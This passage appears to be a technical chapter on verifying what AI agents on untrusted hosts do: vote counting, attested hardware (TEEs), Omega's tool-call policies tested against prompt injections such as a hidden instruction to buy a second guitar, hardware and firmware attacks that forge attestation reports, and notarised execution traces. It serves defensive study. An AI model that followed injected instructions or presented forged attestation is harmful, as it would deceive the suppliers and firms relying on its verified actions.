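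Three copies of one model also share its mistakes. If a web page tricks the model into ordering sixty reams, honest servers may all produce the same order and the vote will be unanimous. Voting can show only that the servers ran the same agent, not that the agent made a good decision. The firm could use a different model on each server, but honest servers would then disagree more often.

Every added host makes a leak more likely, as it does for a replicated registry. If each server independently leaks the firm's prices with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three servers and 30% with seven.

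### Counting the votes and acting once

The supplier can identify the voters more easily than Minsky and colleagues' actuator could, because the three servers stay the same. Each server can have its own signing key, and the supplier can keep a list of the three public keys. A dishonest server can misuse its own key but can't sign for the other two. The list must come from someone the supplier trusts, because an intruder who controlled one server and could add two keys to the list would have a majority without breaking into another server.

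The servers must also avoid buying the paper three times. Three $42 orders would cost $126 and exceed the daily cap, even though each server calculated that its own order was allowed. Pleisch and Schiper note that Schneider's approach assumes a separate copy of the service for each copy of the agent, so each purchase changes only one copy of the service. An ordinary supplier has one stock and one set of accounts, and would treat the three purchases as separate orders.

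The numbers that let the supplier refuse a replayed request can prevent this too. Suppose the firm's signed request 17 asks for paper. Each server attaches the number 17 to its order, and the supplier does the following:

1. It checks each server's signature and counts at most one vote per server for request 17.
2. It ships the paper when two votes agree on the item, quantity and price.
3. It records request 17 as complete, so that a late third vote or a repeated message has no effect.

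If all three votes differ, the supplier ships nothing, and the firm has to decide what to do. Each retry gives a dishonest server another chance to match an honest server's mistake, so the firm should at least limit the number of retries.

This works only if the supplier counts the votes. Most online shops accept an order from anyone who logs in with the right password. If all three servers have that password, any one of them can skip the vote and place any order, so adding servers increases the risk. The firm could keep the password on an office computer that counts the votes and places the order, but it would then have to trust that computer. It could instead give each server only a share of a signing key, so that no server can sign an order alone.

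### Agents that negotiate an answer

Voting among copies of one agent is different from asking a group of agents to reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested group agreement with a game. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained it to the others and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded only if all the honest ones held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer a particular number.

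The team ran 600 games with two small open models and no malicious agents, and only 41.6% succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. A warning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

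The team then added one to four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones and ran 25 games for each group size. Even one malicious agent made agreement much rarer. The honest agents usually ran out of time, which is a failure of liveness, and seldom settled on an invalid number, which would be a failure of safety. The experiment covered one family of small models and one malicious strategy, so stronger models might do considerably better.

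These results don't measure how well replication protects against a lying host. The malicious agents were language models told to disrupt the game, and the simulator ran every agent and delivered every message faithfully. The malicious agents therefore couldn't forge an identity, suppress a message or send different messages to different agents. A Byzantine host can send conflicting messages, and it can withhold or rewrite the messages of the agent it runs.

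The honest agents also had a harder task than the firm's servers do, because they started with different numbers and had to persuade each other to choose one. In a replicated purchasing agent, honest servers should already have the same order, and ordinary code compares the orders and counts the votes. The low success rates are a good reason not to have the language model do the comparing and counting.

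## Attested hardware on a host that is not trusted

The simulation argument assumes the host controls everything the agent runs on. A chip maker can change this by giving each processor a secret key that the machine's owner can't read. The processor uses the key to sign statements about the software it is running. The purchasing agent still can't examine its host from inside, but the firm can obtain evidence the host's administrator couldn't have forged.

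A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks other software from reading or changing it. Intel's SGX usually protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, with its own operating system. The cloud operator still starts and schedules the firm's virtual machine, but the operator's software should no longer be able to read or edit the agent inside it.

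### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the firm wants to give the supplier's password only to an unaltered copy of its agent. It can use remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of which code runs inside the TEE:

1. **Measurement.** The processor hashes the first code that it loads into the TEE. That code hashes the next component before starting it, and so on.
2. **Challenge.** The bookkeeper's computer sends the TEE a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
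3. **Report.** The code in the TEE creates a new pair of keys. The processor then signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key.
4. **Check.** The bookkeeper's computer traces the signature back to the chip maker, then compares the nonce, the firmware version and the measurement with the values it expects.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, her computer uses the new public key to open an encrypted connection to the TEE and sends the password.

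The nonce prevents the host from presenting last month's report after changing the agent. Without the public key, the host could run the genuine agent, pass on its genuine report, and then substitute its own key, and the bookkeeper would send the password to the host.

A running hash can cover many components. If *c*ᵢ is the next component and *m*ᵢ₋₁ the measurement so far, the new measurement is

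*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ᵢ)),

where H is a cryptographic hash and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Raising the spending cap from $100 to $1,000 changes it completely, but so does correcting a spelling mistake. The firm therefore needs a new expected value after every update, and it must get that value from someone other than the host.

The measured software must also prevent an administrator from logging in and editing the agent later, because the report describes only what the TEE loaded at the start. With that restriction, the supplier can run the same check before shipping on credit. The firm's employees could then no longer change the cap and blame the agent.

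### What to measure in an agent

Measuring the orchestration code alone would leave the host free to change other things that determine what the agent does:

| Component | Lie that becomes possible without measurement |
|---|---|
| Operating system and orchestration code | The host removes the spending check |
| Model weights | The host loads a cheaper or sabotaged model |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) | The host adds one that favours a certain shop |
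| Instructions and policies | The host raises the cap |
| Tools | The host installs an ordering tool that changes the seller |
| Graphics processor and its firmware | The host runs the model without hardware protection |
| Request and result | The host attaches a genuine report to a different order |

If the purchasing agent calls a remote model provider, the TEE can measure the provider's address and the code that checks the provider's identity. The encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, so the host can't alter a reply in transit. But the measurement doesn't cover the weights on the provider's machines. Proving to others what a remote service returned requires additional tools, such as TEE proxies and notaries.

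A correct measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code is safe. If the spending check has a bug that lets two simultaneous orders through, attestation confirms that the firm is running the buggy version. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make a similar point about credentials for running software, which authenticate a container without guaranteeing what the process in it will do next. This is a particular problem for agents because a language model's outputs vary. Attestation also can't show that inputs are true, so an attested agent that reads a false price will still make a mistake.

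### Omega, a platform for attested agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that applies these ideas to a whole agent, including its model. The attacker controls the cloud's operating systems, drivers, network, storage and scheduling, and can forge or replay messages. Omega treats models, adapters, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured them, and the design then assumes that each behaves as its measurement implies. The threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (indirect signs, such as timing, that can reveal secrets).

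Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own would be slow and hard to scale, because these machines took about 18 seconds to start in the team's tests and an AMD server can run only about 500 of them. Omega separates the agents with three privilege levels that the processor enforces. A small monitor at the highest level controls the memory permissions of everything below it. The middle level contains the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their actions, and the code that handles storage and graphics processors. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level and can reach the outside world only through the middle one.

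A confidential virtual machine by itself protects only the main processor's memory, so the host could still read a model or prompt on a graphics processor. Omega therefore uses Nvidia's H100 in its confidential mode. Before using it, Omega checks a report signed with keys that trace back to Nvidia. The main processor and the H100 then agree on keys to encrypt the data they exchange, and the H100 rejects requests from outside this encrypted channel.

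Omega's first report to a user covers the platform and includes a hash of the GPU's report to link the two. When an agent finishes a task, Omega measures the request, the user's policy and the result. It combines these measurements with stored ones of the model, adapters and agent code, so it doesn't have to hash a large model for every request.

The team used a program called Tamarin to check this protocol mathematically. They proved that if a user accepts a result, a genuine Omega instance computed it earlier with the required configuration, and that the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the processors' own reports are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can forge them.

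### Policies on external actions

An attested agent can still follow a malicious instruction on a web page, so Omega also checks each tool call and each message to another agent. A policy lists conditions on the destination, the function, its arguments and the number of calls. Omega translates the policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing program for such decisions, and evaluates them in the orchestrator, where the agent can't change them. A rule for the purchasing agent might combine four conditions:

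endpointIs(supplier) ∧ functionIs(place_order) ∧ amount ≤ 50 ∧ numCalls(place_order) ≤ 2.

The symbol ∧ means "and". The published language can count calls but has no condition for a running total, so this rule replaces the $100 cap with two orders of at most $50 each. It would refuse a $60 order that the original cap allowed. The policy can also require a person's approval for an action.

An administrator of the host could replace Fokou's engine, but replacing Omega's orchestrator would change the measurement, so the user's check would fail. The log of tool calls and policy decisions has the same protection because the code that writes it runs inside the TEE. Omega returns the relevant part of the log with each result.

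The team tested policies against five kinds of prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to buy a second guitar. Without policies, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts. With policies, none succeeded, although blocking one kind depended on a user noticing and rejecting an altered payment. The team used mock tools and wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so the result shows that the enforcement works but not that ordinary users would write adequate rules.

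Policies did more for safety than for liveness, because blocking a bad action didn't ensure that the model then made the correct tool call. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, made the correct call for 99% of requests under normal conditions and 71.2% under attack. Policies raised the rate under attack to 81%, because the model sometimes corrected itself after a refusal. A much smaller model made the correct call for 76% of requests under normal conditions, 18.3% under attack, and 27.3% under attack with policies.

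### Speed on confidential processors

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on a server with two AMD processors and one H100. With Llama 3.1 8B, confidential mode reduced text generation by less than 3% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The delay before the first token rose more noticeably:

| Set-up | Model processing | Total delay before the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 15.38 ms | 20.38 ms |
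| Ordinary virtual machine | 16.14 ms | 22.67 ms |
| Confidential virtual machine | 26.09 ms | 31.78 ms |
| Omega | 28.67 ms | 31.33 ms |

Omega's delay was 38% longer than the ordinary virtual machine's, but the difference was less than nine milliseconds. Homomorphic encryption took at least 25 seconds to process a short prompt with a model of about the same size. The tests used different prompts, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. This speed is the main practical argument for TEEs, but using them requires trusting the chip.

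In a set of web tasks, each turn of the loop took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, excluding the time for measurement. Starting an agent took about a tenth of a second. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of that work. Each new input and output added about 0.2 seconds. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical model request.

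The team ran its performance tests on a prototype that lacked two parts of the design, the hardware privilege levels and the measured startup sequence. It estimated from a separate test that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's duration. That estimate is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the complete system works at the reported speed. The results also come from one small model on one graphics processor, and the overhead could be different for larger models that exchange data between several processors.

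### False answers from outside the TEE

A program inside a TEE still relies on the host's operating system for services such as memory, files and the time, which it requests through system calls. In 2013, Checkoway and Shacham's *Iago Attacks* showed that the operating system can make a program undermine its own security just by returning false answers to these calls. They named the attacks after the villain of *Othello*, who manipulates others with lies.

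The attacker controls the operating system but can't read or change the program's memory. It can only choose the numbers that system calls return. This was enough to take over a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes of memory. The attack works because programs trust the operating system to report which memory is free. A malicious system can return an address where the program already keeps important data. When the program later stores something there, it overwrites its own data and may end up running instructions that the attacker chose.

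A second attack used an apparently harmless system call that returns a process's identification number. The Apache web server ran several copies of itself, each starting with the same random data. The copies mixed in their identification numbers and the time to make their encrypted connections differ. A malicious operating system could record a customer's encrypted messages, start another copy, and give it the same number and time. The new copy would then accept the recorded messages as a new connection, so a single money transfer could happen several times.

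Checkoway and Shacham tested an abstract form of protection and didn't claim to have broken any particular product. They recommended protecting specialised programs with a small, carefully designed interface, instead of running ordinary software unchanged in a protected environment. The problem persisted as TEEs spread, and *Emilia* (2021) describes the same risk for older programs that run in a TEE and forward their system calls to the operating system outside it.

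A confidential virtual machine avoids much of this because it contains its own operating system, so the host mainly provides storage and a network connection. Omega encrypts everything it stores on the disk, and its agents can't access the disk or the network directly. However, an old copy of a file is harder to detect than an altered one, which is the problem of rolled-back state.

The host can still mislead the purchasing agent about the time. Suppose the agent asks an honest outside service for the time, and the service signs a reply that includes the agent's nonce. The host can hold the reply back for an hour, so the agent may believe it is earlier than it is. But the host can't get a signed reply to that nonce with a time that hasn't arrived yet. If the agent relies only on such replies, the host can't release Wednesday's $100 on Tuesday afternoon, though it can keep the agent waiting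 on Wednesday morning.

The host can also withhold information from the agent, interrupt its runs or switch off the server, and attestation doesn't prevent any of this. The host can't read an encrypted connection, but it can usually see which company is at the other end. It could block every shop except the one it prefers, and the attested agent would correctly report that only one shop had responded. If the firm automatically restarts interrupted runs, the host could also cut off each run that contacts another shop, until one contacts only the shop it prefers.

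### Attacks that need the machine itself

Everything so far assumes that the host's owner can't break the chip. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that someone who could connect equipment between a processor and its memory could learn which addresses a protected program used. The team put the cost of its equipment at around $170,000, which made the attack seem impractical for most hosts. Between 2024 and 2025, four attacks reduced the price to $1,000 or less:

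| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Brief access to a memory module, or in some cases control of the host's software | About $10 | Memory integrity and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | Installing a device between memory and motherboard | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Installing a similar device that only listens | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
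| TEE.fail | Installing a listening device and controlling the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX attestation keys, and secrets on AMD SEV-SNP |

The BadRAM and Battering RAM attacks make two memory addresses lead to the same location. The processor protects one address, and the attacker reaches the data through the other. According to SecurityWeek, BadRAM does this by having a memory module report a false size when the machine starts. The attack requires access to the module only once (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, *BadRAM*, 2025). The chip maker's firmware can now detect the false size. Battering RAM gets around that defence by creating the overlap while the machine is running, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

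WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic memory encryption used by server processors, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext twice knows that the data was the same both times, and can gradually build a dictionary that links ciphertexts to data. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

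In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5 memory, which newer servers use. They built their device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, and concluded that the earlier figure of $170,000 was far too high. On an Intel server, they used the device to recover the key used to authenticate attestation reports, even though Intel's service rated the server fully up to date. They could then sign a report for any software on any machine, including one without a TEE. The attack takes about three minutes once everything is in place, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

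Chuang and colleagues also attacked systems in use, including dstack, a tool from the company Phala for running software in TDX. With a forged Intel report and a genuine Nvidia report borrowed from another computer, they ran a language-model application without any protection, and it still passed attestation. Grigor and colleagues list an experimental link to Phala's TEEs as one of the features that make the agent framework ElizaOS partly independent of its host. That independence is weak if the machine's owner can forge the report.

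The team recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but the feature doesn't hide the signals that travel to memory.

### Whether physical attacks are in scope

The chip makers don't dispute that these attacks work. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing out that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It therefore declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities, though it suggested an integrity feature on newer processors as a defence against Battering RAM. Intel kept to the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also called both attacks on its processors out of scope and planned no fixes, in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and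 *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia excludes physical attacks too, according to an Ars Technica article copied in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

In practice, a chip maker may fix an attack that is outside its threat model, but customers can't count on it. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for an attack on its security processor that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* states that the attack was outside the threat model. AMD also registered BadRAM, with medium severity, in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, but that attack wasn't purely physical, because AMD's description includes attackers who control the host's software and find a memory module that doesn't meet the standard.

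No software update can fix Battering RAM, its researchers told SecurityWeek. Intel likewise told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The weakness results from a trade-off between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it can protect. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Simpler encryption let servers protect up to a terabyte, enough for large databases and language models. Restoring the stronger protection at that size is still a research problem.

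Not all reports of broken chips concern current servers. In March 2026 a researcher announced that he had extracted an important SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake platform. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access to systems without the latest updates or the recommended settings. This is weaker evidence than TEE.fail, which succeeded on a fully updated server.

### Attacks from the operator's software

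A cloud operator can also attack a TEE without opening the machine. *Fabricked* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. At startup, motherboard firmware configures the connections between the processor, memory and other devices. Cloud operators control this firmware, so AMD's threat model treats it as untrusted. Malicious firmware could skip the steps that lock the configuration and redirect memory traffic later, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attackers could then forge attestation reports and inspect a confidential virtual machine.

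This was a failure of the protection SEV-SNP is supposed to provide, and AMD treated it differently from the physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to concern the same flaw, lists firmware updates for the affected processors. A verifier should therefore reject reports from machines with old firmware. This protects against known flaws, but someone who finds a new one can use it until the chip maker learns of it.

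*TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack on secrecy in which the host reconstructs a user's prompt from a single record of memory accesses. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table. The host can't read the table's contents inside TDX, but it can observe which parts of memory the program touches. Intel (*TDXRay*, 2026) advises developers to write software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets, while AMD (*TDXRay*) considers such techniques known and out of scope for its own processors.

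The host in that attack learns the prompt but doesn't change the order, so the supplier can still rely on the order. The firm might lose a negotiating advantage, though, if the host learned the highest price the firm would pay. A host that knows what the agent is considering can also choose better moments to delay or disconnect it.

### Which hosts attestation can restrain

Attestation is strong evidence when the attacker is an intruder with a stolen administrator password for the rented server, or a cloud employee who works only through a remote connection, because neither can install a device on the motherboard. They would need a software flaw such as the one described in *Fabricked*, and updates can fix such flaws. Even against these attackers, the evidence supports integrity more than secrecy, and the firm has no protection against delay.

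An attestation report is weak evidence when an unknown owner is alone with the machine. This arrangement is common in blockchain projects, where anyone can join a network from any location by presenting a valid report. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator of one such project, BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars each month, could trade ahead of its users without detection. Such an operator could easily justify spending $1,000 on equipment, but someone who wanted to divert an office's paper orders could not.

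However, the value of a single agent isn't the right measure if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. One extracted key can support false reports for many agents, and its owner could sell it. Suppose a verifier accepts 10,000 machines, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of having lost its key to an attacker. The chance that at least one key is in circulation is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

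A chip maker can cancel a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft, and a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. Even an agent in a well-guarded data centre is at risk, because a remote administrator with a stolen key could run an altered agent on an unprotected machine and present a forged report.

The remedy is for the verifier to check which chip signed the report as well as what the report contains. Intel notes that the owner of a data centre can identify its machines by their certificates, and customers can then accept reports only from those machines. Several blockchain projects have begun to require proof of location or lists of approved processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. These checks make attestation much stronger, but they again require some trust in the operator, who must identify its machines honestly and guard them.

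Some cloud operators deserve that trust more than others. KU Leuven (2025) names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a motherboard, and reports that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A large operator can require two people at every repair and separate the staff who handle machines from those who run customers' software. Customers can't verify these rules through attestation, so they have to rely on contracts, inspections and the operator's reputation.

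The supplier, unlike the firm, has reason to prefer that the purchasing agent run on a machine outside the firm's control. If the agent runs in the firm's office, the firm can physically tamper with the machine, and it is the party most likely to lie about an order. If the agent runs on an approved processor in a cloud data centre, the firm would have to find a flaw in the TEE or recruit someone inside the data centre. Renting the server therefore makes the firm's promises about its agent easier to believe, even though it exposes the firm to the server's operator.

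## Proving what the agent did

With attested hardware, the supplier trusts a chip and the people who guard it. The supplier could instead ask for evidence with every order and check it on its own computer. Grigor and colleagues developed a framework for this called VET (verifiable execution traces), which accepts several kinds of evidence, including a report from a TEE, a cryptographic proof, or a signed record of an internet connection.

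### An agent's execution trace

Grigor and colleagues divide an agent into a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools. The transcript is the growing text that the core receives at each step. An execution trace records the whole run:

τ = ((*y*₀, *T*₀), (*y*₁, *T*₁), …, (*y*ₙ, *T*ₙ)).

Here *y*ⱼ is the text that the core produced at step *j*, and *T*ⱼ lists the tool, input and result of each call at that step. If the purchasing agent looks up a price before it orders, Tuesday's trace might be:

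| Step | Transcript the model receives | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Instructions, $38 spent, paper is low | Look up the price of six reams | $42 |
| 1 | All of the above, with the lookup and its result | Order six reams at $42 | Confirmation |

An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text or as the input to a tool. The order is a tool input. To authenticate it, the host runs a program called Prove, which produces a proof π from the order *m* and the trace. The supplier then runs another program, Verify, which accepts or rejects *m* and π.

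Completeness means that Verify accepts every output of an honest run. Soundness means that no host with realistic computing power can get a false output accepted, except with negligible probability:

Pr[*m* is not authentic and Verify accepts (*m*, π)] ≤ negl(λ).

The security parameter λ is roughly the length of the keys. As λ grows, negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a forgery.

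The proofs should also protect secrets. Under minimal disclosure, the host can hide particular values, such as a password, from the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the fact that the output is valid.

### Building one proof from many

No single proof method suits every part of an agent, so each part uses its own. One proof might show that a price service returned $42 for six reams, and another that the model, given a certain transcript, generated a request for a certain order. The verifier checks each proof and then checks that the proofs are consistent with each other. In the example, the transcript at step 1 must equal the transcript at step 0 plus the lookup and its result. If the host changed the price to $60 between the steps, or added a sentence praising one shop, the transcripts would not match. The verifier can make this comparison itself because joining texts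 takes almost no computing power.

The composition theorem states that if every component's proof method is complete and sound, so is the combination. The combination is complete because an honest run produces valid proofs that fit together. For soundness, suppose the verifier accepts an order that the agent never made. The transcript is consistent, so at least one component proof must be false, which contradicts that component's soundness. The chance of forging a trace is at most the sum of the chances of forging each proof. If a trace contains 50 proofs and a host can forge each with a probability of at most one in a billion, the chance that it gets a false trace accepted is at most 50 in a billion.

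The theorem has an important limit. Each proof method is sound against a certain class of adversaries, and the combination is sound only against adversaries that belong to every class:

Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

Suppose a TEE certifies the prices and an independent notary certifies the model's replies. A host that extracts the TEE's key can falsely certify that every shop except its favourite charges $60 for paper. The model chooses the favourite, the notary correctly certifies that choice, and the supplier accepts the whole trace. The notary's method is stronger than the TEE's, but it covers only the replies, so it can't reveal that the prices are false.

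### The agent identity document

A verifier needs to know which agent a trace should match. An agent identity document (AID) describes the core and each tool, with the information needed to verify each one. The agent's identifier is the hash of this document.

Grigor and colleagues give a sample document for a trading agent. For the core, it lists a version of GPT-4o, the address of OpenAI's service, and hashes of two functions. The first function turns a transcript into a request, and the second extracts text and tool calls from the reply. The document also contains the public key of the notary that certifies these exchanges. For the price service, it names a committee of seven machines that must agree on the price. Anyone can assemble the right verifying program from the document.

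Existing descriptions of models and agents don't prove which model a host is running. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the usual summary of a model's training and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find each other, adds a signature that protects an agent's description from alteration. But the signature remains valid if the description names an expensive model and the host runs a cheap one.

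The supplier must still get the identity document from someone it trusts, perhaps as part of its contract with the firm. Otherwise, a dishonest host could write a document for an agent whose instructions favour a certain shop, and then produce a valid proof for every order that agent makes.

### A notarised connection step by step

The purchasing agent's model runs on a provider's machines. The host's recording of its exchange with the provider would prove nothing to the supplier, because both ends of an ordinary TLS connection hold the same session keys. The host could write a false reply and encrypt it exactly as the provider would have.

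A notary removes this ability by holding part of the host's key. TLSNotary, the software that Grigor and colleagues used, distributes the keys as follows:

| Party | Keys during the connection | What the party can read |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The private key of its web certificate and the complete session keys | The whole exchange |
| Host | One share of the session keys, and the firm's password for the model | The whole exchange |
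| Notary | The other share of the session keys, and its own signing key | None of the contents |
| Verifier | The notary's public key | Whatever the host discloses |

The purchasing agent's host then proves an order in six steps:

1. The host and the notary jointly open a connection to the provider, which sees an ordinary customer and doesn't need to change anything.
2. The host sends the prompt and the password. Neither it nor the notary could encrypt them alone.
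3. The provider replies. The joint calculation reveals the reply to the host but not to the notary.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
5. The host sends the supplier the signed commitment and selected parts of the exchange, leaving out the password.
6. The supplier checks the notary's signature and the provider's identity. It also checks that the request and the reply fit the two functions in the identity document, and that the reply contains the order it received.

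Hiding part of the prompt could do harm, unlike hiding a password, because the hidden part might tell the model to prefer a certain shop. The model's reply would still be genuine. If the firm wants to keep its instructions secret, the supplier needs further proof that the hidden text is the agreed text.

The proof still depends on the provider and the notary being honest, because a host and a notary that colluded could invent any conversation. A supplier that suspects the firm should therefore refuse a notary run by the firm. Grigor and colleagues suggest a public notary, one divided among several organisations, or one inside a TEE. They consider an honest-but-curious notary a weaker assumption than a trustworthy TEE. That is convincing for secrecy, since the notary never sees the contents. For integrity, the two assumptions seem closer in strength, because anyone who steals either one's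 signing key can certify things that never happened.

### Proxies, notaries and delay

A TEE proxy is a simpler alternative. A program inside a TEE forwards each request to the provider and certifies both the request and the reply. The program reads everything in plain text, so a flaw that lets the machine's owner look inside the TEE also exposes the firm's password. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend proxies for public data such as prices, and notaries for exchanges that contain secrets.

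They measured both with requests of 500 bytes and replies of one kilobyte. The times are averages in seconds, and the last column divides the time for the 32nd notarised message by that for a direct call:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 | 3.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 | 3.67 |
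| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 | 1.93 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 | 7.89 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 | 6.70 |

The proxy added less than 20% in every case. The notary added about 15% to 80% to the first message, but by the 32nd, a notarised call took roughly two to eight times as long as a direct one. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as "typically under 3×", but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 met that figure at the 32nd message. The claim is fairer as an average over a conversation. For example, 32 notarised messages to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds in total, compared with about 58 seconds for 32 direct calls at the measured speed.

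The ratios differ mainly because some models reply faster than others. By the 32nd message, the notary added 4.3 to 5.2 seconds to every model's response time, which is a larger proportion of a fast reply than of a slow one. The delay grows with the length of the transcript. The team shortened it by opening a new connection for each message and preparing the next connection while the model was still working. With a single long connection, the same notaries could handle only six messages.

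Delays would probably be longer for real agents, because their instructions and tool lists are often far longer than 500 bytes. The team's own notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction. At the test's rate of growth, a conversation would reach that limit after a little over 40 messages. Summarising older messages keeps the transcript short, but if the model writes the summary, that call needs a proof too. Running the notary inside a TEE increased the total time by about 12%.

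### A trading agent with proofs

The team used both methods in VeriTrade, an agent that manages a crypto portfolio. It collects prices from CoinGecko and uses betting odds from Polymarket to measure market sentiment, and a TEE proxy certifies both. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade, and a notary certifies this exchange with the model. VeriTrade places its trades on CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange. It submits a trace with each decision, and anyone can check the trace against the agent's identity document.

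Notarised decisions averaged 5.8 seconds over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also went through a TEE proxy. The team accepted the longer wait to keep its password and prompts away from the proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds is reasonable for an agent that trades occasionally but would seriously handicap one that competes on speed.

An outsider can use the traces to audit VeriTrade's trades and notice one that the agent didn't choose, but detecting it afterward won't by itself recover the money. The traces also rely on the outside services that the framework trusts, so if CoinGecko published a wrong price, a trade based on it would still have a valid proof.

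### Proving the model's own computation

A notary can certify that a reply came from the provider's address, but not which model produced it. This matters if the provider is dishonest, and even more if the firm runs an open model on the rented server, because the host could substitute a smaller one. The supplier then needs evidence about the calculation itself.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. The usual method needs about *n*³ multiplications to confirm this. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

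*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which needs only about 3*n*². For *n* = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the numbers wrap around at a prime *p*, as hours do on a clock, a false *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. The host must fix *C* before it learns *r*, or it could design an error that *r* would miss.

Cryptographic proofs extend this idea to the whole model. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and for each reply it also commits to the intermediate results. It then answers random questions about them. A hash of the commitments determines the questions, so the provider can't choose them and nobody has to send them. The verifier can check the answers without having the weights.

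Grigor and colleagues judged this method impractical for large models, citing for comparison a proof for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, that took about 15 seconds. Proofs for much larger models were already possible by then. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) credits an earlier system, zkLLM, with producing proofs for language models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

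In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype built with several universities and StarkWare. It generates proofs for replies from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

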